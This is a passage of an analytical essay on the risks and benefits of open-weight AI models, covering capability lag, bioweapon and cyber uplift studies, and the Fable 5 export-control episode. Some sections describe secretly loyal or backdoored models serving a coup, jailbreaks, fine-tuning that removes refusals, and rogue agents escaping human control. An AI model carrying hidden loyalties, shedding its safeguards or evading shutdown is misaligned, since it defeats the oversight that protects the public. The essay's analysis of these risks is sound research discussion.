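| Ordinary | 2 times | 3 times | 8 times |
| Twice as fast | 4 times | 11 times | 64 times |
| Ten times as fast | 1,000 times | 185,000 times | 1 billion times |

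Nobody knows what a model a billion times as capable would be like, or whether the phrase means anything. But the table shows that the same lag in months can be a minor disadvantage or a hopeless one.

If the open developers keep their old pace, their lag in time also grows, from four months to forty over the first four months of the tenfold acceleration. In those four months they only reach the level the leader started from, and they need another forty months to reach the level the leader has by then.

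This calculation assumes that progress can continue at ten times the ordinary rate without running short of computing power or waiting for slow experiments. It also assumes that nothing leaks and that open developers get no help from AI themselves, although they can use their own models and buy access to closed ones.

Distillation could break that last assumption, but only if the leader lets outsiders use its new models. A company that keeps them for its own research gives followers no outputs to copy. Theft is a bigger threat to the calculation. If someone stole the weights and published them a week later, then even with progress running ten times faster than usual, the public would be behind by about two and a half months of progress at the usual pace, which is less than one doubling.

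Learning a leading developer's methods could help followers even if they never steal its weights. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the company had redacted METR's report partly because explaining the speed-up might give others a "roadmap" for going faster. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are a precedent. A commenter under *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* recalls that other developers copied the technique within months, and that a $4,500 fine-tune made one tiny model competitive with the frontier in school mathematics. That model was terrible at everything else, so the example doesn't show that a whole system can be copied as cheaply.

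The calculation is also limited because it compares an open model with the leader, while some dangers depend on what a model can do in absolute terms. If a model can help someone make a deadly virus, it doesn't lose that ability when a better model appears. It also gets cheaper to use. In AISI's network test, a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek, the weaker model, for the price of one with Opus. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

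### Why AI 2027 left open models out

Andrew Dickson, who wrote *It Is Untenable*, raised this problem with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, in the comments under the essay. In the scenario, tests in February 2028 show that a new model can plan the creation and release of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. Dickson assumed that open models would stay about a year behind, so almost anyone could have a model with the same ability by February 2029. He also asked why, if the scenario's developers fear losing control of their models in 2027, nobody should fear the escape of equivalent open models in 2028, when some owners will run them without safeguards or free them on purpose.

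Kokotajlo answered that he was not confident, but that the world would have changed by then. He thought some minor laboratory might publish the equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, though even that was not guaranteed. By that time an "army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the military. They would probably discover a terrorist group using the open model to build a weapon. If the group released mirror life anyway, the superintelligences would know how to stop it or at least keep people safe. He wrote that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion (rapid acceleration once AI systems do most AI research) "it is so long that it means irrelevance".

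For the years before that, Kokotajlo argued instead that open models would not be good enough to make such a virus on their own, and that few groups wanted one. Evidence of, say, ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the expertise would have worried him much more.

Dickson asked for research supporting the claim that open models are irrelevant. Kokotajlo replied that the claim depended on the speed of takeoff, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that it followed fairly naturally from the speed in AI 2027. They disagree on this point. If takeoff is fast, a year-old model faces opponents thousands of times more capable, but if it is slow, the model reaches the public while its abilities are still dangerous and nothing much stronger exists to contain them.

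In February 2026 Dickson returned to the argument in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*. He objected that Kokotajlo's answer requires a worldwide surveillance system, backed by military force, within about two years. AI 2027 never mentions such a system. He argued that no country, however capable its AI, could impose one on the others without a diplomatic struggle. Models already offered some help with biological weapons, but the army of superintelligences did not yet exist.

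Speed alone is therefore not enough to secure Kokotajlo's conclusion. Someone must also be willing and allowed to use the stronger systems as police, and those systems must be obedient. If they have turned against their makers, open models may still be irrelevant, but only because the catastrophe has already happened elsewhere. Kokotajlo thought that in the scenario's worse ending, the leading AI would itself attack any rivals that posed a real threat, but that probably none would pose one.

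The evidence from 2026 supports a faster takeoff than many people expected, but not yet one fast enough to make open models irrelevant. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Zvi calculates that progress is several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline, and that simply extending the trend gives full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says they may already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

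But according to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Some of the difference may be because the model was new and its full effect had not yet appeared. People also tend to misjudge their own productivity, and a company does not speed up twelvefold just because each person finishes their own tasks sooner.

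At twice the ordinary pace, a model four months behind has about a quarter of the leader's capability. That is a serious disadvantage, but it would not make the model harmless. Dickson's objection therefore holds as long as progress stays near this rate, while Kokotajlo's argument requires progress closer to ten times the ordinary pace.

The lag can be used to check this. In October 2025, open developers were three months behind. If they had kept their old pace since then and the leaders had moved 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, the lag would have grown to four to five months by May 2026 and five and a half to seven and a half by October. Epoch's figure for the first months of 2026 was four months, which fits this forecast but also fits a gap that has barely changed. An October figure on the same index would be more informative.

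## Do open models guard against a seizure of power?

Some defenders of open-weight models think the best reason to publish weights is the danger that insiders might use AI to seize power, because people who have powerful AI of their own are harder to dominate. The strength of this argument depends on how much advantage AI would give the plotters and how much of that advantage a published model would remove.

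### How AI could make a coup easier

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, overthrow an established democracy.

The most direct way to seize power with AI would be to use it to replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal can stop a coup. A human officer may refuse because of an oath to the constitution, fear of prosecution, or shame. An AI system would have no such reasons to refuse unless someone had built them in.

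The loyalty could also be secret. Someone in charge of an AI project could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help him take power. Davidson and colleagues imagine military robots that pass the army's security tests and carry out a coup once they are in service. If a secretly loyal model helped train its successors, it could hide the same loyalty in them.

A few people might also have exclusive access to the strongest AI. With its superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, company executives or officials could gain power in stages until nobody could stop them. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar also warned that a small elite could gradually gain control of the world's main political and economic decisions without a coup.

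Nobody has staged a coup of this kind, and the models of 2026 could not replace an army. The argument is a forecast about AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work.

### The case for spreading the weights

The case for open models begins with the advantage that a company with the weights has over customers who can only use its service. Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that if AI became extremely powerful, this advantage could make a few companies more powerful than any state. Their lead would also grow, because they could use their full access to build the next model faster than anyone else.

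Howard objected to proposals to license the development of powerful models. His title refers to his fear that such rules would undo the gains of the Enlightenment, when thinkers began asking what would happen if everyone had an education and a vote. He wanted to trust ordinary people with AI in the same way. He thought most of them would use it to create and protect, and that experts on computer security and biological weapons could use its full power to work on defences. He proposed regulating dangerous uses instead of training, for example by requiring anyone who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it.

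Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed the idea of mutual defence in his 2025 response to AI 2027. He objected that the scenario lets the leading AI become enormously capable while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He expected other people to use AI too, for example to detect new diseases, secure their computers and recognise attempts at manipulation. If he is right, defenders only have to make an attack likely to fail, which they can do without matching the leader in everything.

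One objection is that the best AI systems would also be designing the defences, so if they conspired against people, they could deliberately make those defences weak. The same problem would arise if human plotters ran the company that supplied everybody's security software. Open models would help because defenders could use a system that the plotters did not control, but an older and weaker model might not notice sabotage by a newer one.

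Mutual defence also depends on steady progress. An interview with Buterin by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, describes how one developer could make a sudden leap, such as an algorithm that multiplied its effective computing by a hundred, and then find all the other possible improvements before its rivals did. The interview suggests that those rivals would probably fall far behind.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a more limited proposal in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, and says the answer is "not openness at all costs". He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons that would give scientists from many institutions the computing power and models to work at the frontier. He concedes that it would not match the budgets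 of the largest laboratories. He objects to a few private companies deciding who can do this work at all.

### Who switched off Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, customers found out how quickly they could lose access to a closed model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June as the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

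Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

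Anthropic cut off Americans although the government had not told it to. It did so because it had no way to block only foreigners at short notice, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). By the end of the day, nobody outside the company could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) refers to a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

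Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the government's restrictions, while Reuters reported that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Both reports can be right, because the letter cited a regulation about such services but, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the specific concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The company said the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. But a senior official said the company's response to the problem had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

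On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of work with Anthropic as ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests.

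The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Mayer Brown points to a bill in Congress that would give the department authority over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The controls ended within three weeks anyway, but a court might take longer than that to stop an unlawful order.

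None of this was a coup, and the government may have had a real security concern. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. In its June statement, the company objected to the procedure and did not argue for publishing anything, although Constantin (2026) claims in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that it was making the same argument as the defenders of open weights.

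The suspension is still useful for thinking about a coup. Lutnick could not have switched off copies of an open model that people had already downloaded. A president who wanted to deny his opponents the best closed models would need cooperation from only a handful of companies, and would probably get some. Around the same time, OpenAI received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW, and Mondaq indicates that the request came from the government. The June order also did not stop American officials or Anthropic's American staff from using the restricted models. If the danger comes from insiders, an order that removes only outsiders' access increases the insiders' advantage.

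Open weights would have given Fable's users a fallback, though the best open models were well behind Fable. Anthropic's older models stayed online, so many customers could switch to those instead. Downloaded weights would matter much more if a government shut off several companies' services at once.

### Would published weights stop a coup?

Exclusive access is the part of the threat that open weights seem best suited to address, since publishing a model ends it. But plotters would use the best model they had and would have no reason to publish it. Open models are several months behind the best closed products and further behind the models that developers keep for themselves. An executive who trained a model in secret would keep exclusive access to it even if all other developers published their models' weights.

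Unequal computing power is a second problem. Suppose the plotters can run a million copies of a model and a parliament can afford to run only a thousand. The plotters can get a thousand times as much work done with the same weights. A small office can run one capable open model on its own computers, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a single test. Catching up by training a rival model has also become harder. In 2023 Howard thought an organisation could join the leaders for about $100 million, while Konwinski now puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions.

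Having many AIs matters less for some kinds of resistance. A newspaper checking whether a video of the president is genuine, or a judge trying to understand a thousand pages of emergency decrees, needs only one competent, trustworthy model. Open models could keep such people informed and in contact with each other after a government had shut down the commercial services, though they would be much less useful against an army of robots.

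Open weights offer almost no protection against a ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with AI, and may even help him. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse to supply him. Earlier in 2026, according to Reuters, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. A government that downloads a good enough open model doesn't need anyone's permission, and can fine-tune the model to obey its leader and train away any tendency to refuse. An authoritarian state can do the same, whatever the licence forbids, and probably has far more computers than its opponents.

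This drawback of openness is real but hard to measure. Even without open weights, a determined government might force a company to cooperate, take over its data centres or pay a less scrupulous competitor. But overcoming the company's refusal would take time and might alert the public, and open weights would let the government avoid that delay.

The case for open models is stronger when the danger is hidden loyalties. Outsiders can examine a published model instead of trusting its developer, and the developer cannot secretly change the copy they have downloaded. Users of closed models have neither protection. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. The company reversed it after criticism. The policy's purpose was commercial, but a model could behave selectively in the same way to serve a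 ruler while appearing normal to everyone else.

An organisation that has a model's weights still cannot be sure the model is honest. A secret loyalty might show only in response to a particular phrase or situation, and testers who don't think to try it will see nothing wrong. Researchers cannot yet reliably determine a model's aims from its weights. A popular open model could also spread a hidden loyalty, because developers who build variants of it might copy the loyalty without knowing. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Open models make it easier to find several, but suppliers that all started from the same weights are not really independent.

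Open models are probably most useful against the gradual concentration of power that Hadshar describes. If a few companies slowly become indispensable to businesses and governments, an open model that is several months old but good enough for most work gives customers a way to leave. Open models do much less against a small group that uses a secret model to seize power within weeks.

### Transparency without publishing the weights

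Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, used to think that openness in AI development was bad for humanity because it would intensify the race between developers. In April 2025 he explained why he had changed his mind, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He guessed that the public typically heard about a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed, and he expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether it was safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

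Kokotajlo thought that even executives with bad intentions would tell the president. If they didn't and an employee exposed them, he might shut the project down. If he already knew and had agreed to keep the secret, he would see the employee as a traitor. Secrecy would also do little to slow foreign rivals, who would be racing as hard as they could anyway and probably learn of the project by spying. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was kept secret from Congress, but the Soviet Union found out about it.

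Kokotajlo therefore proposed a compromise. The public would know what the newest systems could do and could watch and criticise the people making decisions about them. Scientists could study the systems without terrorists getting the weights. Once its models reached a set score, a company would publish its best internal results. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored API access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system does not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it openly without asking permission. Kokotajlo was more confident of the general direction than of these particular rules.

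This would cover models that a developer has built but not released, which open weights leave out. It would also give outsiders some view of what the leading developers are doing. Weights don't show who is giving a model orders, what it is working on or whether an executive has asked for a version without restrictions. Legislators and employees need to learn such things early, while the army and the civil service are still made up of people who can refuse. However, Kokotajlo's rules apply mainly to companies. A president who was replacing officials with AI could evade them unless the law also required the government to disclose how it uses AI. Davidson and colleagues want governments to adopt principles for this.

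The first reply to Kokotajlo's post objects that even with transparency, power will belong to whoever decides the AI's goals. If the company's leaders decide, everyone depends on their good intentions, and if they inform the president, he can take over the decision. This objection is strong once AI controls the security forces. Until then, people who know what is happening can still sue, strike, legislate or refuse orders, so disclosure is much more useful before that point.

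Ten thousand researchers with API access could also lose it in an evening, as Anthropic's customers did in the Fable 5 episode, and a government preparing to seize power would have a strong reason to cut them off. Hadshar wants several branches of government to have the best AI systems, which could give courts and legislatures a current model instead of one that is months old. If they rented it from the company, they could lose it just as quickly. Keeping the weights on their own secure computers would reduce that risk without making the weights public, although each extra copy would give thieves another target.

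## In which cases could open models cause the catastrophe themselves?

Even if most of the danger lies with the leading developers, an open model could still cause the catastrophe. Terrorists might use one to create a disease, hackers to attack power grids and hospitals, and hostile states to strengthen their armed forces. A copy might run without human control. A cheap new technique might make published models far stronger after release, or an open developer might overtake the closed ones.

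Each case depends on marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already make possible. If a terrorist can get the same help from a textbook, publishing the model adds no risk. Most of the cases could kill a great many people, but only some could plausibly end humanity.

### A disease made with a model's help

Several conditions must all hold before an open model causes an epidemic. A group must want to kill people indiscriminately and must lack some knowledge that the model has. The group must also obtain materials and a laboratory, work unnoticed, and produce a pathogen that spreads faster than people can contain it.

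Models already do well on written tests of the relevant knowledge. In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, Andrew Dickson cites a test of the concepts behind weapons of mass destruction, on which OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% and human experts 60%. But such a test doesn't show whether a model can teach a beginner to work in a laboratory, where much depends on technique. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

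The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 worked with the ordinary internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups received safety training but no instruction in the laboratory work. The five tasks imitated the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

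Four people with the models succeeded (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of people with them succeeded and 55% of those without, though that difference could be due to chance. People with the models also tended to get further before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

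This result is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They gave participants a stocked laboratory and simplified some of the work, so even those who finished had not shown that they could make a virus on their own. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models, which often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

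The number of groups that would attempt an attack also matters. If N groups try, each would succeed with probability p without the open model, and the model multiplies that probability by r, then the release adds N × p × (r − 1) successful attacks on average. With ten groups, a 1% chance each and the trial's estimate of 1.4 for r, that is 0.04 additional successful attacks, or 0.16 at the top of the trial's range. The figures for N and p are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The value of r also depends on what the groups would otherwise use, and it is close to 1 if they could get nearly the same help from a closed model.

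### Trying to make an open model dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers modified the model themselves to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but has technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars for computing.

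The researchers first rewarded the model for answering requests it was supposed to refuse, until it refused almost nothing, and it lost none of its general ability. They then trained it to solve biology problems with a web browser. Some were laboratory protocols in which another model had planted mistakes for it to find. The altered model improved a lot at biology and beat human experts on one set of written questions, but it remained worse than experts at finding faults in protocols.

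The altered gpt-oss also scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the internal biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in making known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" level in biology or hacking, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests, so Wallace and colleagues expected the release to add only a little risk.

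Their comparisons could be wrong in either direction. The version of o3 they used did not refuse requests and was not available to the public, so they may have overestimated the help that attackers already had. But they did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated how much those models could help attackers.

The result also went out of date quickly. As a precaution, OpenAI had begun treating a different closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology shortly before it released gpt-oss. The open model GLM-5.2 has since matched a later OpenAI model in overall ability, so open models have probably passed the level at which OpenAI started taking precautions, although overall ability is only a rough guide to skill in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it did not check whether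 the answers were correct.

Removing safeguards also exposes more dangerous capability in larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, found this pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes, up to 405 billion parameters.

Judging each release by its marginal risk also misses how small increases add up. If every new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each one looks acceptable, but after ten releases the public may have a capability that no developer would have published in one step.

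### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material instead of training it to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed the documents, about 8% of the total, that contained two or more terms from a list they had compiled from texts on biological threats. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. These models knew little about biological threats but did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. Fine-tuning can usually undo ordinary safety training within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of biothreat text.

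A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, such as the right scientific papers. Overcoming the filter by fine-tuning is also cheaper than 10,000 steps might suggest. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing would cost less than $100, provided the attacker already had suitable text and knew how to fine-tune a model.

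Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on protein models, which learn patterns in proteins much as language models learn patterns in text. Scientists use these models to design new proteins, and developers usually publish the weights. When the researchers left viral proteins out of the training data, their largest model became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but stayed just as good with other proteins. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost accuracy and cost at most about $80.

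*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, the method adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the removed text. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. In the smallest model the factor was only three, so the method may work even better in larger models. But the attacker still needed only about 2 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the text used to train the model. The suppressed model's answers to medical questions took longer to recover.

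Filtering and suppression could stop a group without machine-learning expertise, which helps if most would-be attackers lack it. They would not stop a competent team. They also depend on every open developer choosing to use them, and they do nothing about models people have already downloaded. Hacking is harder to filter than biology because writing good software requires knowledge of how software fails.

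### Why defence against a disease is slow

Some people who generally support open models still worry that attack will outpace defence in biology. A company can fix software overnight, but human bodies remain vulnerable in much the same ways. Scientists had the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines that December. By then the virus had spread around the world, and people in many countries waited much longer for a dose. Air filtration, stocks of good masks and early detection would help even against an unknown disease, but governments would need years to set them up. A lag of four to eight months between the leading models and open ones gives governments far less warning than that.

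There is less evidence that attacks are quick. Most beginners in the trial failed over eight weeks, even though they were given a laboratory and materials. A real attacker would also have to test the result and spread it. But an attacker who fails can try again in secret, and nobody can withdraw the model once its weights are published.

An epidemic several times worse than Covid would be a terrible disaster, but it wouldn't threaten humanity's survival. A disease that threatened our survival would have to reach almost everyone, including isolated communities, and kill almost everyone it reached. Mirror life, the danger in AI 2027, might do that, but making it would probably require models far more capable than those in the trial.

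### Attacks on computer systems

A catastrophic cyberattack requires a model that can turn software flaws into working attacks, a skill open models are already acquiring. The attack must also hit systems people need to stay alive, and the damage must last longer than people can manage without those systems.

The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a series of tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both good and harmful uses), and the model refused none of them, The Next Web reports. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added a published jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing a working attack and stated no malicious purpose. The two findings are consistent if SaferAI's tasks also stated no malicious purpose.

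Users can remove an open model's refusals, so its capabilities matter more than what it refuses to do. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test of a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2 on work ranging from short technical exercises to research on real targets. The model did best on the short exercises, solving three that took several steps and required it to change its approach after a first failure.

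Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. In August 2026 the company said the model was so good at this that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access in the meantime. A few days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and OpenAI's own agents had just broken into Hugging Face. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which reports his warning, suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated. It cites the British and American test in which Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice. But Kimi K3 is a different model, so its result is weak evidence about one that Z.ai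 trained for this skill.

A two-week delay helps if the partners use it to find and fix flaws, but a fix protects only those who install it. Once a fix is public, it can even help attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong and then attack everyone who has not updated. ExploitBench puts the model in a similar position by giving it each flaw together with the patch. Browsers usually update themselves within days, but hospital equipment or power station controls may run old software for years.

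Open models can also help defenders. When Hugging Face was responding to the July attack, a closed model's safeguards blocked its requests, so it used an open model instead. Defenders have to examine attack code, so their requests can look much like an attacker's. Closed developers offer less restricted models to organisations they have verified, but a victim may not have time to get verified during an attack. The incident shows that safeguards can hinder defence when it is most urgent and that an open model can be a useful fallback, though one incident cannot show that open models help defenders more than attackers.

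Skilled hackers can probably already do any single task a model can do, so they gain more from its speed and scale. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and work on a larger scale. Such an attack could kill thousands of people by shutting down hospitals or electricity for weeks, but it is much harder to see how it could kill everyone unless it set off a war.

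### States that cannot train a frontier model

Some governments have more to gain from open models than any terrorist group does. Dickson argues in *It Is Untenable* that North Korea, Iran or Russia may never train a frontier model, but each has armed forces, skilled hackers and computing power of its own. He worries about what they might do with an open model only a year behind the frontier, especially if they feared a permanent shift in the balance of power. That fear could become acute just as an American or Chinese developer approached superintelligence.

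The trial of beginners has little relevance to state attackers, because a state can employ trained biologists and give them a proper laboratory. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with experts and a budget in the millions, which resembles a government programme more than a terrorist cell. Such a programme could also easily restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out.

Open models matter here only if they give a state something it couldn't get otherwise. A government can spy on a closed developer, steal its weights or buy access through a front company. For some purposes it doesn't need a large model. When Dickson suggested that AI might lead to assassinations by drone, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that someone can fly the drone themselves, as people do in Ukraine. If the target jams radio signals, the operator can steer through a fibre-optic cable. Even a drone that guides itself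 would need only a tiny image-recognition model.

A poor or isolated country may have a few good weapons scientists and be unable to hire more. An open model that could do much of their work would let the country attempt weapons projects that were previously out of reach. Özcan and colleagues also warn that open releases can make misuse easier for well-resourced actors. The worst result would be a small state able to kill billions of people, which none can do today. Some people who think the fear of terrorism is exaggerated take this danger more seriously.

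Governments have more reason than terrorists to hold back, since they have territory to lose and rivals who can retaliate. An engineered disease might also spread back to their own population. But deterrence depends on the victims knowing who attacked them, and it may fail with a leader who expects to lose power anyway. A weapons programme would probably take years, even with help from a capable model. An attack could threaten humanity's survival if the programme had produced something worse than existing nuclear arsenals, and would otherwise be a very large disaster.

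### A model that nobody controls

An agent running on an open model might keep operating after its owner lost control of it, or someone might deliberately let it operate without human control. To cause a catastrophe, it would then have to keep buying or stealing computing time, evade attempts to shut it down, and gain enough power to do serious harm.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo accepts that rogue AI is a real concern, but argues that spreading copies across the internet would gain an AI little power. He thinks people should worry more about AI systems that seize power from inside influential institutions. A rogue copy starts without the computing power, passwords and staff trust given to a system that a government or company relies on. It must also find suitable hardware; CAISI, for example, used data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. A hosting company that discovered the copy could close its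 account.

Dickson has not answered Ngo directly, but he addresses the same question in his criticisms of AI 2027 and of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He is almost certain that people will lose control of powerful open models, because so many will run them and some will take no precautions. He expects some users to give up control on purpose, as in the ChaosGPT experiment of 2023, when someone told an agent to destroy humanity. He expects others to run agents unchecked in financial markets or use them to hack for money. In February 2026 he added that Anthropic could learn to control its own models and still not protect anyone from an open model, because that model's users may ignore Anthropic's methods.

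This is a good argument that somebody will lose control of an open model, but it doesn't show that the model would become powerful afterwards. One reader commented under *It Is Untenable* that a fully self-sustaining model "might not be existential" but could be a considerable nuisance once it was superhuman at hacking and persuasion. That seems about right for models not much stronger than today's. Such a model could still do great damage if it carried out the kinds of cyberattack described above and nobody could fully remove it.

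Companies and governments also use open models, however, so Ngo's contrast between the internet and influential institutions is not the same as the contrast between open and closed models. If a popular open model had acquired a goal that nobody intended, its copies could already have passwords and be trusted inside those institutions. The most important institutions would probably give their most sensitive work to the best closed models, unless cost or distrust of a foreign supplier ruled those out. Ngo's argument therefore makes escape onto the internet look less dangerous, but it does not show that open models are safe when they stay where people deployed them.

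### A cheap advance that anyone can copy

A new technique might turn weights that are already public into a much stronger model. Small groups would have to be able to afford the technique, and the improvement would have to be broad enough to be dangerous. Even careful testing before release would not reveal this risk.

The usual example is reasoning training, which other developers copied in 2025, sometimes for less than $5,000. In this training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model is adjusted to strengthen whatever led to the correct ones. A commenter on Dickson's essay had assumed that a dangerous model would always require an enormous data centre, which governments could find and shut down. After seeing how cheaply developers copied reasoning training, the commenter feared that "one good paper" might show everyone how to turn a mid-sized open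 model into a weak form of artificial general intelligence.

Computing power limits how far this can go. Reasoning training runs the model for every attempt at a task, so the cost rises with the size of the model and the length of the task. A week-long research project takes far more computing to attempt than a school mathematics problem, and its result is much harder to check. The same commenter mentions estimates of $3 billion or more for training xAI's Grok 3, which is at least 600,000 times as much as $5,000. A small group can adjust a model trained on such a budget, but it cannot repeat the training or run many large experiments of its own.

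OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous supports this. Wallace and colleagues had a large budget and the company's best training methods, but they expected only targeted improvements because gpt-oss had already had a lot of this kind of reinforcement training. Their biology results roughly matched that expectation. Having several copies answer a question and taking the most common answer did not help either. Reasoning training produced large gains with few resources when open models had not yet had any. Developers now apply it before release, so outsiders have less to gain by adding more.

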